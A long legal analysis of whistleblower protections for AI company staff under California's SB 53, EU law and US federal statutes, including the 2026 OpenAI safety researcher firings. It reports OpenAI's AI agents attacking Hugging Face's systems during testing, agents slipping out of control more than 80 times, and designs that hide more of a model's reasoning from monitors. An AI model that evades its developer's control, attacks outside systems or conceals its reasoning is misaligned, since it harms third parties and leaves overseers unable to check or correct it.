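The September amendments removed protection for the contractors and outside evaluators whom AI companies hire to look for dangers. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, consider outside evaluators best placed to oversee a model because they do not face the same conflicting incentives as the company's staff. If the company ignores an evaluator's findings of serious danger, the Act does not protect her when she takes them further, and she may have signed an NDA.

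Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that the Act covers certain contractors. That argument would be harder to make for an outside evaluator, because the Assembly committee recorded that the amendments left red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors without protection.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing to the Public Press. He said that if the law protected too many people, more would use it unfairly, and that AI companies were worried about their trade secrets. This is a good argument against protecting leaks to newspapers, but a weaker one against protecting reports to a manager or the Attorney General, especially since the Act exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law.

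### More than 50 people in a single incident

Critics also object to the threshold. LawAI calls it unprecedented and fears it will discourage reports, because the size of a new kind of disaster is hard to estimate. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, told the Public Press that employees would need "a crystal ball" to know whether they were protected.

She exaggerates somewhat, since an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger and does not have to prove how many people would die. Business groups, by contrast, wanted a clear-cut rule, according to the Assembly committee. They thought even the final wording was too subjective for research, where experts may disagree about what counts as a risk.

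A high threshold makes less sense for deciding which whistleblowers a company may fire than for deciding which risks it must assess and report on. Paperwork about every small hazard would be expensive, but a warning about 20 deaths takes no more effort to read than one about 60. New York already protects reports of substantial and specific dangers without requiring a minimum number of victims.

The single-incident rule has a better justification. A product with hundreds of millions of users may contribute to more than 50 serious injuries over several years, and without the rule almost any widespread fault might count as a catastrophe. But the rule excludes some dangers that clearly belong in the Act. If a model helped ten people make chemical weapons and each poisoned ten victims, no single incident would have more than 50 victims, though the total would be 100. LawAI gives a similar example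 of hundreds of deaths at different times. An employee could argue that harms caused by one flaw in the model are a single incident, but the Act does not define "incident".

Luskin also criticises the exclusion of lawful federal activity. She cites the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but damaged people's health for decades. The exclusion could matter if the armed forces use a frontier model in a dangerous but lawful way.

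### Are safety staff the best informed?

The best argument for limiting the protection to safety staff is that they know the most about the risks. LawAI accepts that the limit should lead to better-informed reports. A biologist who has tested a model for months can judge its answers about pathogens far better than an accountant who has read an alarming message on Slack.

However, the requirement of reasonable cause already excludes an unsupported report from the accountant. If she has found an internal memo in which the biologist describes the danger, her report may be as useful as one from the biologist, who may be too frightened to come forward. The limit therefore does little to improve the quality of reports, and its vagueness may discourage reports from people who qualify.

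Ganz and Koch object more broadly that the Act leaves too much to individual employees. A developer must publish its risk assessments, but Ganz and Koch say it need not reveal the specifics of a risk or act on it before harm occurs. An employee may then have to risk her career to tell the state about it. They hope that the Office of Emergency Services will demand more detailed assessments. The Act does not clearly give the office that power, and it lets large developers propose their own schedule for sending summaries of internal risks.

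### The first year

In February 2026, a month after the Act took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge how well it was working, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services initially offered companies only interim contact details for reporting incidents, as the lawyers Gray and Noveroske told their clients.

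As of November, California still had to settle which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026). New York and Illinois have meanwhile passed similar laws on frontier AI.

California returned to independent audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for auditing AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. If more companies hire outside auditors as a result, more people without SB 53's protection will learn about dangerous models. The new laws set standards for auditors' independence, but an auditor can still lose a client by reporting a danger.

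The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, though only the legislature can change them. From the same date, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the reports that covered employees have made.

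## Who may receive a report

An engineer can lose her legal protection by sending an accurate report to the wrong person. Section 1102.5 protects reports to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to another employee who can investigate or correct the violation. It also protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. SB 53 has a narrower list of recipients for reports of catastrophic risk, and California's Attorney General is the only state agency on it.

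| Recipient | Does California law protect the report? | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes, if the manager has authority over the employee or the problem | Stop a test or repair a fault immediately |
| Internal channel | Yes, if it leads to someone with that authority | Investigate and inform the directors |
| Regulator or prosecutor | Yes, though SB 53 omits some agencies | Demand documents and sue |
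| Outside safety evaluator | Not expressly | Test models and publish findings, within the limits of its contract |
| Journalist | Not expressly | Publish the story and protect the source's name |
| The public | Not expressly, though a separate law protects political activity | Put pressure on companies and legislators |

These answers assume that the report also has a protected subject, such as a suspected violation of law.

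### Managers and internal channels

A manager can act faster than anyone else, for example by stopping a dangerous test the same day, and the employee doesn't have to disclose trade secrets outside the company. But the law does not protect a complaint to a colleague who has no power to act on it. A message in a group chat that includes the head of research is probably protected, though writing to him directly would be safer.

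The manager who receives a report may want the test to go ahead. Months before OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives repeated this account from The New York Times. If the account is accurate, the warning reached people who could have prevented the attack, and they did not act on it.

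SB 53 requires an anonymous channel through which a report can reach the company's directors even if a manager is reluctant to pass it on, but the company still decides what to do about it.

### Regulators and prosecutors

A government agency can force a company to answer. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month and sued the company on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that it had published its own technical report and an independent one.

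The case also suggests why an agency with a subpoena may still need an insider. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. An employee who had worked on the incidents could tell the state which records to demand.

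California's Labor Code also requires the Attorney General to run a general whistleblower hotline, which anyone can call about a suspected violation of law. Staff refer calls to the appropriate agency and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The hotline covers every industry, so the staff on duty may not understand a report about model weights. Callers can help by explaining the danger in ordinary language and saying which documents prove it.

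On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked people with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to use her office's whistleblower portal. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says they can do so anonymously. James did not name a company or announce an investigation. Her office can already enforce New York's data-security law and seek civil remedies under the federal law against computer hacking. The state's RAISE Act on frontier AI will add duties for developers in January 2027. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* warns companies that the appeal covers contractors as well as employees.

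James then created an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. It will lend technical expertise to investigations throughout her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). This expertise may matter to potential whistleblowers as much as the portal does, because they have little reason to risk their jobs for a report that nobody at the agency can assess.

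An engineer in California may not be protected if she reports through the New York portal. Section 1102.5 refers to government agencies without limiting them to Californian ones, so it probably protects her if she reports a violation of federal or Californian law. But if she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, she has to rely on SB 53, and New York's Attorney General is not on its list of recipients. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on the list either, although it receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents. She would be safer sending the report to California's Attorney General.

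### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Questions about who may receive a report are hardest when a company invites outsiders in. Three OpenAI safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs around the beginning of October 2026 after a dispute about contact with such outsiders. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported the dismissals on 1 October.

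The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three researchers had worked on a 2025 paper about "chain of thought", the written reasoning that some AI models produce before answering. People can read this text to see what a model is planning. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid this change.

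Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version with Greenblatt. He says he had removed the company's secrets from it and that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

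OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the inquiry and messaged Greenblatt on the company's Slack and the encrypted app Signal. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would get too little access. METR published its report in late August.

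On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

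Each researcher gives a different account of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak says the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

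All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. He later sounded less certain. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing the cause had been a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep.

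On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees asking the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with peers elsewhere. They also wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

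OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company also agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models. OpenAI did not publicly describe the further breach, and Associated Press (2026) noted that it gave no more specific reason for the dismissals.

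In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. No public answer, lawsuit by the researchers or official finding about the dismissals seems to have appeared by early December. Members of the minority party cannot force a company to answer. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both houses on 3 January 2027. An employee who then testified to a congressional committee about a suspected violation would have a good claim to protection under section 1102.5, because the committee would be a public body holding an inquiry.

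### Is an evaluator a protected recipient?

METR is a private organisation, and neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 mentions outside evaluators. An OpenAI employee who reports a danger only to METR therefore has no clear protection under either law, even if METR understands the danger better than any government agency.

Korbak could argue that his case is different because OpenAI had chosen METR to investigate and had told him to work with it, so telling METR about a problem was a way of telling OpenAI. The argument is sensible, since a company should not be able to appoint an investigator and then punish an employee for answering the investigator's questions. But the statute refers to another "employee" with authority to investigate, and METR's staff were not OpenAI's employees. The argument is also weaker for Signal messages if OpenAI had approved only other means of communication.

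The researchers' internal warnings fit the list of recipients much better. Balesni says he took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak says he had raised concerns internally for months. All three worked on safety at a large frontier developer, and SB 53 was in force when they lost their jobs, so they have a good case that they were covered employees.

The researchers would still have to show that the subject of their report was protected. OpenAI could argue that they had only disagreed with it about which kinds of model to build, and California law generally does not protect disagreements over policy. The researchers could answer that a model evading its developer's control is one of the catastrophic risks SB 53 lists, and that the Hugging Face attack showed the danger was real. Their claim would be strongest if they had warned in writing that a particular OpenAI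 model could cause a disaster because nobody could monitor its reasoning. A general proposal for the whole industry would help them less.

An evaluator also has less freedom than a regulator to act on what it hears. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot study. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The post quotes terms that bar one of the other assessors, Apollo Research, from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still say publicly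 that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

The restriction has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or may reveal a trade secret in conversation. It also means an engineer who confides in an evaluator may take a considerable risk and still not get her warning published.

### How a court would test OpenAI's reason

If the researchers sued and could show that their internal warnings were protected, the case would depend on whether those warnings contributed to the dismissals. If they did, OpenAI could still defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway.

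Many people would find it alarming if OpenAI fired Korbak only because he talked to METR too freely, but that explanation could help the company's defence. If California law does not protect those conversations, they could be a lawful reason to fire him. Korbak would then need to persuade a jury that his warnings to OpenAI's own leaders also contributed to his firing.

The timing is ambiguous. The researchers had criticised the company for months, and OpenAI fired them only after the leak investigation. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad to be allowed to say so, as thezvi records. OpenAI could use that post to show that it tolerated criticism. The researchers could reply that the investigation gave executives a chance to remove people they already found troublesome.

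A court would want to know which rule each researcher broke, whether it was in writing, and what happened to other employees who had done the same thing. OpenAI's security staff questioned other people too. If some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated them differently. It told the Journal that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the executive's email was not in itself a problem, so it would need to identify what else she had done wrong.

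Neither side can use the missing messages, whether to show that the researchers' conversations were harmless or to prove a leak. The gap may hurt OpenAI more, since it has the heavier burden on its defence, unless it has other evidence of the "significant breach of trust". Such evidence could decide the case in its favour. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping any such evidence private now, but a court could make the company produce it.

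The phone checks probably do not settle the matter. California generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages, but allows them to request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. A court could ask whether OpenAI had reasonable grounds to suspect each of the three.

The researchers can still complain to the Labor Commissioner until about the start of October 2027.

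### Journalists and the public

A newspaper can alert people whom a regulator might take months to reach, and California's constitution protects a journalist from being held in contempt for refusing to name a source. But this does not stop the employer from looking for the source. The Information's article about Astra led to searches of employees' phones within weeks. An employee whom the company identifies as the source cannot rely on section 1102.5 for that disclosure alone, even if the story is true and important.

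An employee who leaks information about a violation is in a better position if she has already reported the same violation to an agency or an executive. The employer is still not allowed to fire her for that earlier report, though it could argue that it fired her for the leak.

Public warnings can be very effective. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September after reading METR's findings and warned that some AI researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. His warning spread widely within days, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed the idea of slowing down, or "pacing", frontier research. A confidential complaint would probably not have had that effect. But a public warning is a poor way to report a fault that criminals could exploit before the company repairs it.

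California separately gives some protection to employees who campaign. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, and the California Supreme Court held in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979) that these include supporting a cause. More than a thousand AI company employees, including Wang, signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support pacing. An employee whose company had a policy of dismissing people for signing the letter could use these sections without proving that anyone had broken a safety law. The sections would not allow her to publish confidential test results to support her campaign.

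### How European law treats the same choice

The European Union allows reports to a wider range of recipients. Its Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, whether they use the company's internal channel or go straight to a competent authority. The recipient must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and say what has happened to it within three months, though an authority may take up to six months in a justified case.

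The Directive also protects disclosure to the public, including through a journalist, in three cases. An employee may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

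Suppose an engineer in Paris discovers that an AI company has concealed a serious incident from European regulators. She reports it to the authority, waits three months and hears nothing. If she then gives the evidence to a newspaper, the Directive's rules should protect her. An engineer in Palo Alto who did the same could lose her job for going to the newspaper, though not for reporting to an American agency.

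The Directive covers contractors, shareholders, managers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. It also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once the whistleblower shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for justified reasons other than the report. To be protected, she must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported, that her information was true.

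The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. People who work with a model's provider, including contractors and shareholders, can use it anonymously (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). They can write in any official EU language and send evidence in any relevant format (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). People without such a connection can use a separate complaint tool (CADE, *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*).

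The channel opened before the legal protection took effect, and the European Commission acknowledged that early users could face retaliation, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Some may already have been protected if their report also concerned a field the Directive covered, such as product safety or personal data. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that protection for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act in general was set to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models on the same date, with the power to demand information and impose fines. A whistleblower who reports now should therefore have a legal remedy and a recipient that can act, but she has to bring any claim under the national law that implements the Directive, and those laws differ.

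European law still requires a breach, so it is narrower than SB 53 in one respect. But the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who reports that her company has ignored such a risk can usually describe the failure as a breach of that duty.

The Directive would not automatically protect a private message to METR, because METR is not a public authority and a private message is not a public disclosure. But the Directive allows a company to appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. If a company appointed METR, METR would become a protected recipient, and the company's staff would know that before they wrote to it.

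An engineer employed in California can use the AI Office's channel, but the Directive probably will not help her if her employer fires her. It is also uncertain whether a court would treat the AI Office as a "government agency" under section 1102.5. If the conduct may also break American law, she should also report it to an American authority.

### What companies tell their staff

Companies can remove some of this uncertainty by saying in advance whom their employees may talk to. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. The same month, Anthropic promised in a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that staff could report breaches of the framework anonymously. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, launched a campaign in 2025 for more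 companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. When a policy is public, outsiders can check, for example, whether it covers contractors, and employees can read it without attracting attention by asking the personnel department for it.

A policy for reporting misconduct may not tell a researcher how to work with an outside evaluator. Anthropic addressed this in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff access similar to its own employees'. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the internal design of its models. An Anthropic researcher can therefore normally discuss a failed safety test with METR, but should leave out the model's architecture.

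The three former OpenAI researchers asked the company for similarly clear rules. Such rules would protect OpenAI's secrets better than a general warning to be careful, because employees would know what to withhold. They would also make it harder for the company to fire someone for a conversation it had allowed. Until a company has such rules, a cautious employee who finds a danger should report it to an executive or a government agency before discussing it with an evaluator.

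## Federal protections that depend on the product

Section 1102.5 applies to every industry in California, but an engineer's federal protection depends largely on what her company makes and whom a fault could hurt. Suppose four engineers at four companies discover that the same vision software sometimes fails to detect a person lying on the ground. The first company uses the software in factory robots, the second in home robots and the third in self-driving cars. The fourth, a private chatbot developer, uses it to describe camera images to blind people. All four engineers warn their managers and lose their jobs on 1 March.

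The first engineer has until 31 March to complain to the government, and she can't sue under the federal statute that covers her. The second and third have until 28 August, and either may eventually get a jury trial. The fourth probably has no federal claim unless she had already told the SEC that her company was deceiving investors.

In California, all four could also consider a state-law claim. In a state such as Georgia, where the nurse who reported understaffing had no remedy, an engineer may have only a claim under a federal statute.

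### Hazards to workers

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers from punishing employees for complaining about unsafe work. It covers almost every private-sector employee in the country. Employees don't have to go to the government first, because raising a concern with their employer is also protected, according to an OSHA fact sheet on the Vermont Department of Labor's website and the Code of Federal Regulations (2019).

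An employee has only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint under section 11(c) with the Labor Department, which includes OSHA. Gruendel sued 80 days after Figure fired him, so unless he had already filed such a complaint, he was too late to use section 11(c). The department investigates and is supposed to tell the employee its conclusion within 90 days. According to OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*, if the department finds a violation, it must sue the employer, and the court can order the company to take the employee back with back pay.

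The statute does not let the employee herself sue, and federal courts have refused to infer that right. If the department rejects her complaint, her federal claim is normally over. She also faces a harder test than under California law, because the department's rules require her to show that the employer would not have acted against her if she had not complained. An employer with both a lawful and an unlawful motive can therefore avoid liability more easily.

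The engineer at the factory-robot maker has the strongest claim if the robot endangers her own colleagues, for example in a test area. Her claim is less certain if she is worried about workers in a customer's factory, because federal workplace rules mainly bind the employer whose staff use a machine, not the company that built it. She could argue that section 11(c) protects any complaint "under or related to" the Act, and that a warning about a robot crushing factory workers is plainly related to workplace safety. But a cautious lawyer would want her complaint to have mentioned the danger to her colleagues too.

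### Products for the home

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 protects employees of companies that make, distribute or sell consumer products. Federal law defines these products broadly as articles for consumers to use in or around the home, among other places. A humanoid robot that folds a family's laundry should qualify, even if the family rents the robot. The definition excludes medical devices, so a robot that lifts patients may not qualify.

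The engineer may report to her employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. The law protects her whether she acts on her own initiative or "in the ordinary course of the employee's duties", according to the text in OSHA's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)*. An employer therefore cannot defeat a safety engineer's claim by arguing that she was merely doing her job.

She has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Retaliation is judged by a two-step test, as under section 1102.5. If the department finds reasonable cause to believe her, it must order the company to reinstate her, and the company can't delay her return by filing objections. If the department considers her complaint frivolous, it can make her pay no more than $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. She may take the case to a federal court if the department hasn't reached a final decision within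 210 days, or within 90 days of receiving a written determination, even an unfavourable one. Either side can request a jury there.

The procedure is generous, but the law may not cover what the employee reports. She must reasonably believe that the company is violating one of the laws that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces, or a rule made under them. The Commission has detailed standards for cribs and bicycle helmets, but an engineer worried about a walking robot would mostly have to rely on the manufacturer's general duty to tell the Commission promptly when it learns that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

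That duty generally begins only with sales. If the company has sold 500 robots and managers decide to keep quiet about the vision fault, the engineer can report a suspected violation. She may have nothing to report under this law if the only robots are laboratory prototypes, although she could prevent more injuries at that stage. If the company lends robots to test households, she could argue that it has already begun distributing them.

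A chatbot is harder to describe as a consumer product, because software on a website doesn't look much like an "article", though the same chatbot inside a talking toy would be part of a consumer product.

### Cars, and rewards for informants

The engineer at the self-driving car company has the most useful of the three product-safety laws. Section 30171 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of employees providing motor vehicle safety information*, protects an employee of a vehicle manufacturer, parts supplier or dealership who gives her employer or the Secretary of Transportation "information relating to any motor vehicle defect". She doesn't have to connect the defect to a broken rule. A car that fails to detect a person lying in the road is an example of a defect, whatever the regulations on automated driving require.

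The law gives narrower protection to an employee who refuses to take part in an activity. She must reasonably believe that the activity violates federal vehicle-safety law, so an engineer who objects to a road test would be wise to report the defect as well as refuse to help.

The deadline, burden of proof and main remedies are much the same as for consumer products. One difference is that an employee can go to a federal trial court only if the department misses its 210-day limit and she did not cause the delay in bad faith. If the department issues a final order against her in time, she must challenge it in an appeals court, which reviews the decision without holding a new trial.

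A self-driving company that installs its sensors and software in another company's cars might argue that it is neither a manufacturer nor a parts supplier. The statute's neighbouring section on rewards defines a parts supplier as a maker of motor vehicle equipment, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, said in 2016 that it regards software as equipment. The engineer therefore has a good answer, though a court would not have to accept the agency's view. A maker of small delivery robots that travel on pavements is more likely to fall outside both laws. Its product probably isn't a motor vehicle, because it isn't built mainly for use on roads, and it isn't a consumer product if only businesses buy it.

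Under Section 30172 of the U.S. Code, *Whistleblower incentives and protections*, the Secretary of Transportation may award informants between 10% and 30% of the money collected if their original information about a dangerous defect leads to penalties of more than $1 million. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, when it paid more than $24 million to a whistleblower who had provided information about Hyundai and Kia. That case concerned the recall of cars with faulty engines, not automated driving.

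To qualify for the reward, an informant must normally use the company's internal reporting channel if it has one that protects employees from retaliation. She may skip it if she reasonably believes that using it would lead to retaliation or that the company already knows about the problem. The Secretary can also waive the requirement for good cause.

Contractors can receive these rewards, but section 30171 protects only employees from retaliation. A freelance test driver who reports a braking fault could therefore collect a large award but have no claim under the vehicle-safety law if the company ends her contract.

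### When a safety problem deceives investors

The fourth engineer has no product-safety law to rely on, so she has to look for another kind of violation. A company may not lie to investors about anything important to them, which can include the safety of its product. Suppose her company is raising money and tells investors that independent tests found no serious errors in its image descriptions, but she knows the tests found dozens. If she reports that the software endangers blind people, she is reporting only a safety problem unless she adds that the company is hiding it from investors, which would make her report one of suspected securities fraud as well.

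The false statement must be material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. A fault that could stop the launch of the company's main product probably qualifies, while a bug in a minor feature probably doesn't. Vague claims such as "we take safety seriously" seldom support an employee's case because they are hard to prove false.

Two federal statutes protect people who report such deception. According to PolicyRisk's *Civil Action to Protect Against Retaliation in Fraud Cases*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. A report to a supervisor is enough. Zuckerman Law, which represents whistleblowers, notes that SOX can also cover warnings about consumer products when a company conceals a significant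 problem from its shareholders.

The employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. If the department has not reached a final decision after another 180 days, she can go to federal court. If she wins, she can get her job back, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. SOX also overrides any advance agreement to arbitrate such disputes, which is an advantage in an industry where private arbitration is common.

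But SOX mainly covers companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, along with subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts, according to the text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. It therefore protects AI researchers at Google or Meta but not most employees of private start-ups, and xAI was private when Ba fired Kim.

The Act also mentions contractors of public companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act protected employees of a private firm that managed public mutual funds. An engineer at a private AI company that supplies a public one could try to use this ruling. Lower courts have tended to limit the ruling to fraud connected with the public company, so it would not help her much if her employer deceived only its own private investors.

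### Why the SEC must hear first

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can protect employees of private companies, because its ban on retaliation applies to any "employer" and the law against securities fraud also covers private share sales. An employee can sue directly in federal court, has at least three years to do so, and may recover twice her lost pay.

The Supreme Court limited this protection in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers but not the SEC about suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him. The Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. SOX protects internal reports, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline.

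The ruling follows the text closely, but it penalises people who first give their company a chance to correct a problem. Gruendel warned Figure's leaders that changing the safety plan the company had shown investors could look like fraud. Neither Act protects a warning made only inside a private company, which may help explain why his lawsuit relies on California law.

The chatbot engineer should therefore write to the SEC before she tells her manager about the investors, or at the same time. SEC rules also limit a company's power to stop her with an NDA. Even then, she may have trouble proving her case if the company never learned about her letter, since it could say it fired her for complaining internally.

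An employee can also lose by skipping a required administrative step. Proskauer's *Colorado Federal Court Dismisses SOX and Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Claims Emphasizing Administrative Prerequisites* describes the case of an anti-money-laundering officer at the payments company Sezzle, who alleged that she had complained about an algorithm that wrongly listed some borrowers as delinquent and reported them to collection agencies. The court dismissed her claims under both Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank.

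### The four engineers compared

| Engineer's employer | Main federal protection | Time to act | Who can take the case to court | What she can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-robot maker | Section 11(c), for hazards to workers | 30 days | Only the Labor Department | Job, back pay and other suitable relief |
| Home-robot maker | Consumer-product law, for suspected violations | 180 days | The engineer, after 210 days without a final decision or within 90 days of a written determination | Job, back pay, compensation and legal fees |
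| Self-driving car company | Vehicle-safety law, for defects and violations | 180 days | The engineer, after 210 days without a final decision | Job, back pay, compensation and legal fees; possibly a separate reward |
| Private chatbot developer | Dodd-Frank, for securities violations she has reported to the SEC | At least three years | The engineer, immediately | Job, double back pay and legal fees; possibly a separate reward |

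These protections can overlap. The home-robot engineer can also use section 11(c) if the machine endangers her colleagues, and any of the first three engineers can use SOX if her employer is a public company that has misled its shareholders. The chatbot engineer has the longest deadline and the largest multiple of lost pay, but only for a report about investors. She has no federal protection for warning that the software might lead a blind person into danger. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA) is meant to close this gap.

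### What counts as a contributing factor

SOX uses the same two-step test as the consumer-product and vehicle-safety laws, and a long dispute over its first step could affect employees covered by any of the three. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that colleagues on the trading side were pressuring him to slant his reports, and UBS later fired him. A jury awarded him $903,300.

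The Second Circuit appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury had not been required to find that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. In February 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employee must prove that her report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer had a retaliatory motive, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. If a manager dismisses an engineer because her warning upset a customer, the company can be liable even if the manager feels no hostility towards her.

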